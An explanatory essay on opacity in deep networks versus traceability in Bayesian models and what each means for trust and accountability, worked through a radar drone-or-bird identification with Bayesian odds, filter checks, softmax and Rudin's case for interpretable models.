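# Opacity in deep learning and traceability in Bayesian models: effects on trust and accountability

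## What opacity, justified trust and accountability mean

People now use computer models to help make many decisions that used to rest on human judgment alone. A loan officer reads a credit score before approving a loan, and a radiologist sees a program's estimate of how likely it is that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. To use a model's output sensibly, the operator, meaning the person who makes or approves a decision with it, needs to know which inputs mattered, how they led to the output, and how much confidence it deserves. This is fairly easy to find out for some models, such as Bayesian statistical models, and close to impossible for others, such as deep neural networks.

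A Bayesian model starts from a stated assumption and revises it with data, using a rule of probability called Bayes' theorem. In the loan example, the statistician writes down a prior, which is what the model assumes before anyone looks at the applicant, perhaps that five in every hundred borrowers default. The statistician also writes down a likelihood, which is how probable the applicant's record (two missed payments, say, and nine years in the same job) would be for someone who goes on to default and for someone who repays. The theorem combines the prior and likelihood into a posterior, the probability of default given the record. A loan officer who thinks five in a hundred is wrong for this town can find that number, dispute it, change it and see how the result changes. The model's confidence follows from the same assumptions, so it is only as good as they are. If they do not match the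 process that produced the data, a fault called misspecification, the posterior can be badly wrong, but the assumptions are still written down for people to challenge.

A deep network is a stack of layers, with no such list of assumptions about borrowers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and, in a very common design, replaces any negative total with zero before passing the result on. The weights typically start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs small batches of past loans through the network, measures how far the outputs are from what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Nobody chose any of them to represent income or prudence, and usually nobody can say after training what a given weight represents. The last layer often produces a number between 0 and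 1 that people read as a probability, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that nine in ten loans with a score of 0.9 will default. A model's calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and somebody has to check this against outcomes.

The difference between opaque and traceable models is one of degree. A patient person can work through a neural network with six weights on paper, but almost no one can follow a Bayesian model with ten thousand interdependent parameters. The difference also depends on the reader, since a model that a statistician follows easily may be incomprehensible to a loan officer.

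### Opaque to whom, and why

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow why it gave its output. The definition that most philosophers cite comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science some years before deep learning took off. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. X may be able to overcome this opacity by studying the process. But a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know all of those elements, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can examine and justify every step.

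Which steps count as "relevant" in this definition depends on the person. Humphreys illustrates this with a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, separates two ways in which opacity depends on the person. Individuals differ in what they know and in what they want from a model, and humans as a population share limits on how much information they can process. The word "all" causes more trouble. If it is read literally, one forgotten step makes a household spreadsheet opaque to its author, which is why Humphreys allowed in a footnote that one could define partial opacity as well. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, prefers a later version by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, which requires that the person have access to the steps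 of the *justification* and be able to survey them. That is closer to what a loan officer needs, which is the grounds for the score and only rarely every multiplication behind it.

An output is traceable if someone can follow it back to its inputs, assumptions and intermediate steps, and each of these has a known meaning. Deep networks usually fail the last condition. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel points out that someone with the input and weights of a smaller network can follow every unit's response through to the final answer. That person may still not know how much each unit contributed or why the network got the answer right. Creel also corrects Humphreys, who attributed opacity partly to the speed of computation. She argues that size and complexity prevent inspection, since even a trivial sum runs too fast to watch,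 but a programmer can inspect it afterwards.

Opacity has several causes, and they call for different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in work from 2016 that Creel and Müller both quote, distinguished three:

- **Secrecy.** A credit bureau keeps its scoring formula as a trade secret. Disclosure would cure this.
- **Lack of expertise.** The bureau publishes its code, and the loan officer cannot read code. Training, or a colleague who can read it, would help.
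- **Scale.** An engineer has the code, the weights and every relevant skill, and still cannot turn millions of small numerical adjustments into reasons that a person can follow.

Müller sorts the cases by depth instead. He calls opacity "shallow" when a bank could find out why it refused a customer but does not tell her, "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and "deep" when no analyst could find out, however hard everyone tried. Much of the public anger about black boxes concerns shallow opacity, which a company could end by choosing to disclose its reasons.

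Creel distinguishes three levels at which skilled people with full access can still fail to see how a program works. At the level of the *algorithm*, a person may not know what rules the program follows overall. In climate models, her example, programmers add local fixes over the years that make the model run but have no basis in theory, until nobody can state what procedure the whole program follows. At the level of the *code*, a person may know the intended procedure but not how the program carries it out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. At the level of the *run*, the problem comes from the particular hardware or data. Some scores for the risk of reoffending use a person's prior arrests as an input. Where police arrest one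 racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be skewed too, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal it.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Writing down a prior and a likelihood makes a Bayesian model transparent at the level of the algorithm, but faults can still hide in the data and in the software that computes the posterior, as they can in any other program. A deep network's code may be short and clear, but nobody can state the procedure that training has produced.

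Opacity in models that learn from data can also be divided into two kinds. A model is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why a given input leads to a given output, such as why a loan applicant scores 0.9. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot explain how the data produced the learned numbers, such as the weight a network gives to postcodes. A model can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. For example, a very large spam filter of the older, probabilistic kind may hold a separate probability for each of a million words. That is too many for anyone to keep in mind, so it is hard to explain how the filter classifies a long message, but anyone can recompute any one of the probabilities by counting messages. Deep networks are usually opaque in both ways. Training one again on the same loans in a different order can produce different weights.

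### Trust, reliance and the evidence behind them

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whatever the operator does with the model's advice. Beliefs shape trust, and trust leads to an intention, but the operator may not act on it. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance, yet people often ask whether operators trust a model when they want to know whether operators use it well.

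Over-reliance means following a model's advice further than its capabilities support, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting advice that its capabilities do support. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. A single outcome is weak evidence of either over-reliance or under-reliance. A loan officer who follows a well-tested model into one of its rare errors has still made a reasonable decision, while an officer who follows it on an untested type of loan has over-relied, even if the borrower repays. The evidence is clearer over many cases, because operators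 who over-rely accept a lot of wrong advice and operators who under-rely reject a lot of right advice.

Lee and See add that trust can be about right on average but wrong in particular cases. If a credit model does well on salaried applicants and poorly on the self-employed, an officer who places the same moderate trust in all its scores will rely too little on those for salaried applicants and too much on those for the self-employed.

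Justified trust is willingness to depend on a model because of good evidence that it will perform as needed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar concept, *warranted* trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the model works would change how much people trust it. In the paper's example, well-funded projects tend to have both good models and polished interfaces, so a polished interface is correlated with quality. But if the user trusts the model because of the interface, someone could secretly degrade the model and the user would trust it just as much. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

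Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also argue that trust is always trust *to do something*, which they call a contract. "I trust this model" is incomplete until someone says whether the contract is accuracy, equal treatment of racial groups, privacy or something else. They describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation then shows that the model is right more often about some kinds of applicant than others. Its accuracy has not changed, but the user can now tell when to rely on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar point, that a user's ability to evaluate trust does not make the model more accurate and at best improves how people use it.

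On this account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how the model reasons and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's record, as when a doctor has made correct diagnoses for years. A traceable Bayesian model can support both. Trust in a deep network has to rest mostly on its record, so the operator is really trusting the tests that produced that record. That is reasonable only while the test cases resemble the cases in use. If they stop resembling them, which is one form of distribution shift, an impressive record may be poor evidence of how the network will perform. Traceability supports intrinsic trust only when the operator knows enough to judge the reasoning. A layperson who reads a small, legible decision tree on a specialist question gains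 no intrinsic trust from it, because the layperson doesn't know what good reasoning on that question looks like.

### Accountability

Accountability belongs to people and organisations. It exists when an identifiable person or body has a duty to explain a decision, someone else has the standing to judge the explanation, and consequences can follow. It differs from reliability. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, as tabulated by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, list accuracy and reliability under technical robustness, and auditability, the reporting of harms, openness about trade-offs, and redress under accountability.

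Reliability and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose a bank uses a deep network with an excellent record of predicting default, and it refuses a woman a loan. When she asks why, branch staff tell her that the system has decided, which is much the reply that Müller imagines from a bank. Head office sends her to the software firm, which says that lending decisions are the bank's business. No one on the staff has the authority to overturn a score. The system is reliable, but nobody is accountable for what it does. Now suppose she applies to a small credit union that uses a crude points table, which is wrong about a third of the time. There is full accountability despite the poor table, because a manager signs every refusal, gives the reasons in writing and answers to a complaints board that can reverse the decision and order compensation.

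Opacity affects accountability through the duty to explain. Müller argues that the worry about opaque systems grows out of our ordinary practice of justifying what we do. When the applicant asks why, she wants reasons from the people who used the system, not a causal account of the model's weights. Even if the model is opaque, those people can still say why they chose it, how they tested it and why they followed it this time. It is contested whether that is enough, and whether there is a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly take the blame.

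### Four positions on whether the difference matters

Some researchers hold that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can inspect from the start rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. Computational reliabilists answer that belief in a model's output is justified if the model is shown to be right most of the time, whether or not anyone understands it. Others doubt the contrast between opaque networks and traceable statistical models, because a large statistical model can be as hard to follow as a network, and few of the people who depend on it could check its assumptions. Still others value traceability but think deep networks can acquire it, through better tools for examining their internal workings or designs that give the intermediate steps a meaning.

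## One identification traced through a Bayesian model and a deep network

The two kinds of model are easier to compare when both are applied to the same decision. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a small object flying low towards the ship, and the watch officer has to decide whether it is a drone or a bird. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Air defence operators have mistaken birds for drones. In September 2026, Lithuania closed Vilnius airport for 38 minutes and a NATO fighter took off to intercept a suspected drone that turned out to be a flock of birds, according to NDTV's *NATO Jets Scramble To Intercept Drone, Discover It's Just Birds*. Interia's *Rosja chce pokazać, że jesteśmy słabi. Mają taktykę na zmylenie radarów NATO* (2026), a Polish news article, describes a similar false alarm in eastern Poland a week earlier.

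### The Bayesian calculation

The Bayesian model starts from a prior probability of 0.10 that a small contact in these waters is a drone. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds of a drone are 0.10/0.90, or one to nine.

Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation if the contact is a drone divided by its probability if the contact is a bird. The ship has three observations:

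- The radar return is about as strong as a small drone's. In the ship's records 60% of drones and 10% of birds give a return like this, so the ratio is 6.
- The contact flies fast and straight, as 40% of drones and 10% of birds do. The ratio is 4.
- The microphone picks up no propeller noise. It picks up none for 45% of drones at this distance and for 90% of birds (the ship's own machinery sets it off the rest of the time), so the ratio is 0.5.

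The ratio for the radar return is no higher than 6 because some birds reflect about as much radar energy as some drones. *An Investigation of Rotary Drone HERM Line Spectrum under Manoeuvering Conditions* gives this as the reason people often mistake drones for birds. A radar that also detects the motion of propellers and wings would justify a larger ratio, since *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* found clear differences between the two.

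Bayes' theorem in odds form combines the prior with the three ratios:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{P(\text{drone})}{P(\text{bird})} \times \frac{P(\text{radar}\mid\text{drone})}{P(\text{radar}\mid\text{bird})} \times \frac{P(\text{speed}\mid\text{drone})}{P(\text{speed}\mid\text{bird})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{drone})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{bird})}$$

$$= \frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 4 \times 0.5 \approx 1.33$$

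Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 1.33/2.33 = 0.57. The contact is slightly more likely to be a drone than a bird.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each input makes its own contribution to the total:

| Input | Ratio | Contribution to the log-odds | Probability of a drone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/9 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Radar return | 6 | +1.79 | 0.40 |
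| Speed | 4 | +1.39 | 0.73 |
| Sound | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.57 |
| Total | 1.33 | +0.29 | 0.57 |

The log-odds column is a better guide to what mattered than the probability column, because contributions in log-odds are the same whatever order the evidence is added in. The radar return made the largest contribution in log-odds. Speed raised the probability by more (33 percentage points, compared with 30 for the radar return) only because it was added second.

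The philosopher Charles Peirce described this additive property in 1878 and called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence" (*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, 2013). *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes explaining a model's output by showing people these weights, and cites evidence from neuroscience that log-odds are a natural unit for human thinking.

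### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose a second officer objects that it is migration season and only two in a hundred contacts are drones. The prior odds fall to 1/49, and the evidence still multiplies them by 12, so the posterior odds are 0.24 and the probability is 0.20. The officers agree about everything the instruments recorded. They disagree only about the prior, which they can settle from the season's records.

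A wrong prior can cause large errors even when the measurements are good. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) simulated a system that tracks drones with mobile-phone signals. With a single transmitter and receiver, their tracker could not determine a drone's height, so they had to assume one. When they assumed 15 metres for a drone flying at 55 metres, the typical error along one horizontal axis rose from 7.3 metres to 33.7 metres with the same measurements.

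The officers can question the sound in the same way. If the wind is so loud that the microphone would have missed a drone, silence is equally likely from a drone or a bird. The ratio becomes 1, and the probability of a drone rises to 0.73.

Multiplying 6 by 4 is correct only if the radar return and the speed are independent *within* each group, so that birds with a strong return are no more likely than other birds to fly fast. This assumption, which statisticians call conditional independence, is easier to overlook than the others because it is not one of the four numbers. It may well be false here. General Tomasz Drewniak, a former head of the Polish air force, told Interia that a flock of birds resembles a drone in both speed and size. If so, the birds that resemble drones on radar will tend to resemble them in speed as well.

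The general rule does not require independence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) explains that the ratio for each new piece of evidence must be conditional on the earlier evidence. Suppose the ship's records contain 900 birds, of which 90 gave a drone-like return. If the two observations were independent, one in ten of those 90, or 9 birds, would have flown at a drone's speed. Suppose the real number is 24, because large birds and flocks account for most of the strong returns. Then 27% of the birds with a drone-like return also fly like drones. The figure for drones is still 40%, so once the officer knows the radar return, speed adds a ratio of only 1.5. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.33.

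So the answer drops from 0.57 to 0.33, although the prior and the evidence are the same. The officers could have read every number in the original calculation without noticing the problem, because the assumption lay in the decision to multiply. The same problem can arise with drones. *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN* notes that the pattern rotor blades leave in a radar signal may depend on how the drone is moving.

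The ratios may also be wrong. If a ratio of 6 is right, returns with that ratio should turn up six times as often among drones as among birds. Ratios computed from a statistical model do not automatically have this property, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out, so someone has to compare them with data.

### Testing a model's confidence with a tracking filter

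The ship gets the contact's speed from a tracking filter, which is itself a Bayesian model. For each new radar measurement, the filter predicts where the contact should be, then combines the prediction with the measurement into a new estimate. The next prediction starts from that estimate. The most common version is the Kalman filter, which assumes that errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

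Suppose the filter predicts that the radar will measure a distance of 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 5. Two sources of uncertainty make up that figure: 4 metres for the contact's position and 3 metres for the radar's own error (4² + 3² = 5²). The radar measures 112 metres. Engineers square the gap and divide it by the square of the standard deviation, which gives the squared normalised error:

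$$\frac{(112-100)^2}{5^2} = \frac{144}{25} = 5.76$$

If the filter's assumptions are right, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The value of 5.76 is above 3.84, so the check raises an alarm.

The alarm shows that the measurement was unlikely under the filter's assumptions. If those assumptions were correct, a value this large would occur about 1.6% of the time. But the alarm doesn't show why it occurred. The contact may have turned sharply, the radar may be less accurate than the engineers thought, the reading may belong to a different bird, or the value may be due to chance. Even a filter with correct assumptions will exceed the 5% limit about three times a minute if it takes one reading a second. The alarm is also not direct evidence about whether the contact is a drone, although an unreliable track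 would make the speed estimate unreliable too.

The filter's uncertainty doesn't depend on how surprising the reading is. After the reading, the filter moves its estimate to about 107.7 metres and cuts the standard deviation of the position from 4 metres to 2.4. It would have made the same cut if the radar had measured 100 metres. The standard calculation therefore gives a smaller uncertainty even after a reading that was improbable under its own assumptions, so engineers have to run the check separately.

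Averages over many readings are more informative than one alarm. For a filter that measures a single quantity, the average should be close to 1. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that a much higher average suggests the filter is over-confident or biased, and a much lower one suggests it is too cautious. If the filter's assumptions hold, the average over 20 readings will fall between about 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of cases. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes how engineers can also monitor a filter in use by averaging over its most recent readings.

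Even a good average can mislead, because the check compares predictions with measurements, not with the contact's true position. A second check uses the true position, but *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that engineers can run it only in simulation or with an external system that supplies the truth. Gurung and colleagues could run both checks because they had simulated the drone, and the two gave opposite results. Their filter measured three quantities, so the first check should have averaged 3. It averaged 0.55, which made the filter look too cautious. The second check should have averaged 4 but averaged 23.29, which meant that the filter was badly over-confident.

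Gurung and colleagues traced part of the problem to the distance measurements, which were nearly all about 8 metres off in the same direction. Because the measurements agreed, the filter's estimated uncertainty kept shrinking around the wrong position. Any change to the assumed measurement noise that improved one of the two results made the other worse. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the uncertainty from such a filter in later decisions. A ship's crew can't look up a drone's true position, so they would have seen only the reassuring result.

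### Checking the rest of the model

*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) mentions a test much like the tracking check. That test amounts to a posterior predictive check, a standard way to test a Bayesian model against data.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain why statisticians need such checks. Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among the hypotheses on a list, assuming that one of them is exactly true. It can't reveal that the right one is missing. If the contact is a balloon, the calculation will still divide all the probability between drone and bird. This is a realistic worry, because General Drewniak mentioned balloons as a possible cause of false alarms.

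Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American voting that assumed richer people leaned Republican to the same degree in every state. Graphs of the survey averages against the model's curves showed a poor fit. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They learned this by comparing the model with the data, without calculating the probability that either model was true.

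A statistician runs a *prior predictive check* before fitting the model to any data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes a version with three steps. The statistician chooses a summary that experts understand, establishes its plausible range, and simulates data from the prior to see whether the summary falls in that range. On the ship, the summary could be the number of drones in a thousand contacts. With a prior of 0.10, each simulated log will contain about 100 drones. If officers who know these waters would expect 20 at most, the prior is too high.

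The check is more useful in larger models, where priors that each look reasonable can combine into an unreasonable one. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, simulated models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from 2, 4 or 15 yes-or-no inputs, with the same moderate prior on the effect of each input. With 2 inputs, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely from one simulation to the next. With 15, it was usually close to 0 or 1. A ship's model with priors like these would start by assuming that nearly all contacts are drones or that nearly none are.

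A prior predictive check can miss a flaw in the model because the experts are wrong or because nobody thought of the right summary to check. For example, the simulated logs might contain a believable number of drones but show no relationship between a bird's speed and its radar return.

For a *posterior predictive check*, the statistician fits the model to real data, here a log of past contacts that the crew later identified. She then repeatedly draws parameter values from the posterior and uses each draw to simulate a log of the same length. She compares the simulated logs with the real one. The simulated logs have about 9 birds (usually between 4 and 15) that combine a drone-like return with a drone-like speed, but the real log has 24. She can tell from this difference that the model is wrong and which assumption to examine.

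She will find this only if she makes that comparison. If she checks the share of birds with a drone-like return and the share with a drone-like speed separately, each will be 10% in the real log and about 10% in the simulated ones, so the model will appear to fit. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that no general plot or number can reveal every aspect of a model's predictions. They also show that common plots can hide problems. A smooth curve drawn through the data may blur a sharp edge, such as the speed below which a radar ignores objects.

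Testing the model on the same log used to fit it is also risky, because the model has already adapted to that log. Cross-validation avoids this by fitting the model to part of the log and testing its predictions on the rest.

*Simulation-based calibration* tests the computation. The drone calculation needs only a pencil, but in larger models software usually has to approximate the posterior with random draws, and the software may get it wrong. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

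1. Draw a value for a parameter from the prior, such as the share of birds that give a drone-like return, and treat it as the truth.
2. Use that value to simulate a log of contacts.
3. Run the software on the simulated log and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value. The answer is a rank between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times.

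If the software is correct, every rank is equally likely. If too many ranks are close to 0 or 99, the true value often lies at the edge of the draws or beyond them, so the software's posterior is too narrow. A single simulated log can't show this, because even correct software leaves the true value outside its 95% interval about one time in twenty.

When the test fails, the fault could be in the program that simulates the logs, the code for the model or the method of approximation. Older versions of the test would also pass software that ignored the data and returned the prior, because the "true" values come from the prior too. Modrák and colleagues solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the simulated data, especially the likelihood. Bürkner and colleagues recommend also checking how narrow the posterior is, since a calibrated posterior can still be too wide to be useful.

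Priors that are too wide can generate unrealistic data, and software that works well on realistic data may fail on it. Gelman and colleagues recall a study whose prior generated air pollution denser than a black hole.

Simulation-based calibration also can't show whether the model fits the world, because the simulated logs follow the model's own assumptions. If the model treats speed and radar return as independent, every bird will be simulated that way. Gelman and colleagues say more generally that a model is hopeless if it fails on its own simulated data, but may still fail on real data even if it passes that test.

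### The same contact in a deep network

The ship also has a camera, and the officer can give a picture of the contact to a deep network trained on labelled photographs of drones and birds. The picture is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel, so the input is 150,528 numbers. Engineers have also trained such networks on spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a radar signal change over time.

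In a common design, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, a grid covers three pixels by three, or 27 numbers, and the network computes their weighted sum. With only three numbers in place of 27, one step might look like this:

$$(0.8 \times 1.2) + (0.6 \times -0.7) + (0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.58$$

The layer passes 0.58 on. Another grid with the weights −0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 would give −0.13 for the same pixels, and the layer would replace that negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same kind of arithmetic on the results of the layer before it. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, which for this picture is 4 for "drone" and 0 for "bird".

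A formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{drone}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 1} \approx 0.98$$

The results are always positive and add up to 1, whatever the scores are and however the network computed them. Even a picture of a balloon would get two such numbers, so the network shares this weakness with the Bayesian model.

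An engineer can log every step of this calculation. If the first layer has 64 grids, it performs about 87 million multiplications on this one picture, and a person reading one line of the log per second would need almost three years to get through them. A computer could search the log, so the main difficulty is interpreting it. A line might record that unit 311 in the seventh layer produced 0.58, but nobody assigned unit 311 to wings, propellers or anything else. By contrast, the +1.39 in the Bayesian calculation is the contribution of the contact's speed.

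The last step of the network is similar to the Bayesian calculation. The difference between the two scores, 4 − 0, is the log-odds of the network's answer. In many networks, each score is a weighted sum of a few hundred numbers from the layer before, plus a constant. An engineer can therefore divide the log-odds of 4 into a few hundred contributions and rank them, just as the statistician divided 0.29 into four. But if the largest contribution comes from unit 311, the officer learns nothing useful from that unless researchers can establish afterwards what the unit responds to.

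The officer who thought that a prior of 0.10 was too high would find no stated prior to correct in the network. The mix of photographs in the training data has a similar effect, but nobody stated it as an assumption about these waters. Suppose half of the photographs showed drones, and the network's 0.98 is reliable for that mix. In waters where one contact in ten is a drone, the same picture would justify odds of 54.6 × 1/9, or a probability of about 0.86.

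That correction works only if the 0.98 was reliable, and the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that. If an engineer halved every weight and constant in the last layer, the scores would become 2 and 0, and the network's confidence would fall to 0.88. It would still give the same answer for every picture, so its accuracy would not change.

The network has an advantage over the simple Bayesian calculation because it doesn't assume that the clues in the picture are independent. If large birds tend to look like drones in several ways at once, training can adjust the weights to allow for it. But training can just as easily adjust them to fit a coincidence in the photographs, such as most of the drones appearing against a clear sky. It would be hard to tell from the log of multiplications which had happened.

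Some checks on Bayesian models can't be run on a network like this one. Gelman and colleagues point out that predictive checks need a model that can generate artificial data. An ordinary image classifier can label a picture but can't produce one, so an engineer can't compare simulated pictures of birds with real ones. She can still test the network's labels and confidence on photographs that were not used in training.

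The table sets the two routes to an answer side by side.

| | Bayesian model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A stated prior and three observations that people chose: radar return, speed and sound | 150,528 pixel values; training determined how much each one matters |
| Mapping from inputs to answer | The prior odds times three ratios. Each number has a known meaning, and an officer can change it and recalculate | Many layers of weighted sums. An engineer can log every step, but the intermediate numbers have no assigned meaning |
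| Uncertainty | 0.57 follows from the prior, the ratios and the assumption of independence. It is wrong if they are wrong, and people can dispute each of them | 0.98 follows from two scores and the softmax formula. No written assumption about drones or birds lies behind it, so people have to test it against outcomes |

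## The case for using inspectable models when the stakes are high

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can inspect from the start, rather than opaque models with post-hoc explanations. These explanations, which a separate method produces after the model's output, are the usual response to complaints about an opaque model that performs well. Rudin's main reasons are that they are unreliable and that a skilled team can often build an inspectable model that is about as accurate.

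Rudin calls inspectable models "interpretable". She means models whose builders have restricted their form so that people can use them or so that they respect known facts about the subject. For a table of measurements, this often means using few inputs, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. She refuses to give one definition for every field. Her main examples are rule lists, points tables and additive models, so her argument supports using a Bayesian model only if people can follow the model.

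### Why an explanation may not be enough

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, a loan officer who reads ten explanations should expect about one to be for a case where the models disagree.

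A simple model that approximates an opaque one may use different inputs, even when their outputs agree. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. Her objection is about which inputs COMPAS uses and doesn't show that its scores are fair.

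Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps therefore don't explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one can trust neither the explanations nor the opaque model behind them. The conclusion about the model doesn't follow, because wrong explanations remove one reason to trust it but don't change how well it performed in testing.

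She also raises two practical objections. First, judges have to combine a score with facts that the model never received. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know that. Second, models with many inputs are vulnerable to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

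### Whether an equally accurate model exists

Rudin's best-known evidence is a model that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is as follows:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
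4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of both kinds of error. Courts therefore gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secret formula, which is embarrassing for a product they pay for. The result is only weak evidence about deep networks, though. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and that it would probably count as inspectable if its owner published the formula.

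In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again, so in work like this inspectability can raise accuracy.

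Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that simple models can be accurate. When data are limited, many models usually perform almost equally well while making different predictions. Rudin calls this collection the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, but this is not guaranteed, and even if one exists, it may be hard to find. Rudin presents the idea as a theory that further cases could support or undermine.

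She accepts that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but says she has never encountered such a task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

### Koch's version from military sensor fusion

Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, works on sensor fusion, which combines radar, camera and other data into one picture of a situation. He would keep using opaque models but restrict their role, whereas Rudin would replace them where she can.

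Koch argues in *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems* that responsible use requires people to be able to control a system comprehensively and consistently, and he calls using technology they can't control "immoral per se". He thinks neural networks make control difficult because they are "greedy, brittle, and opaque". They need more representative training data than armed forces usually have. Tiny changes to an input can mislead them completely, as when added noise that people don't notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. They also supply correlations without reasons.

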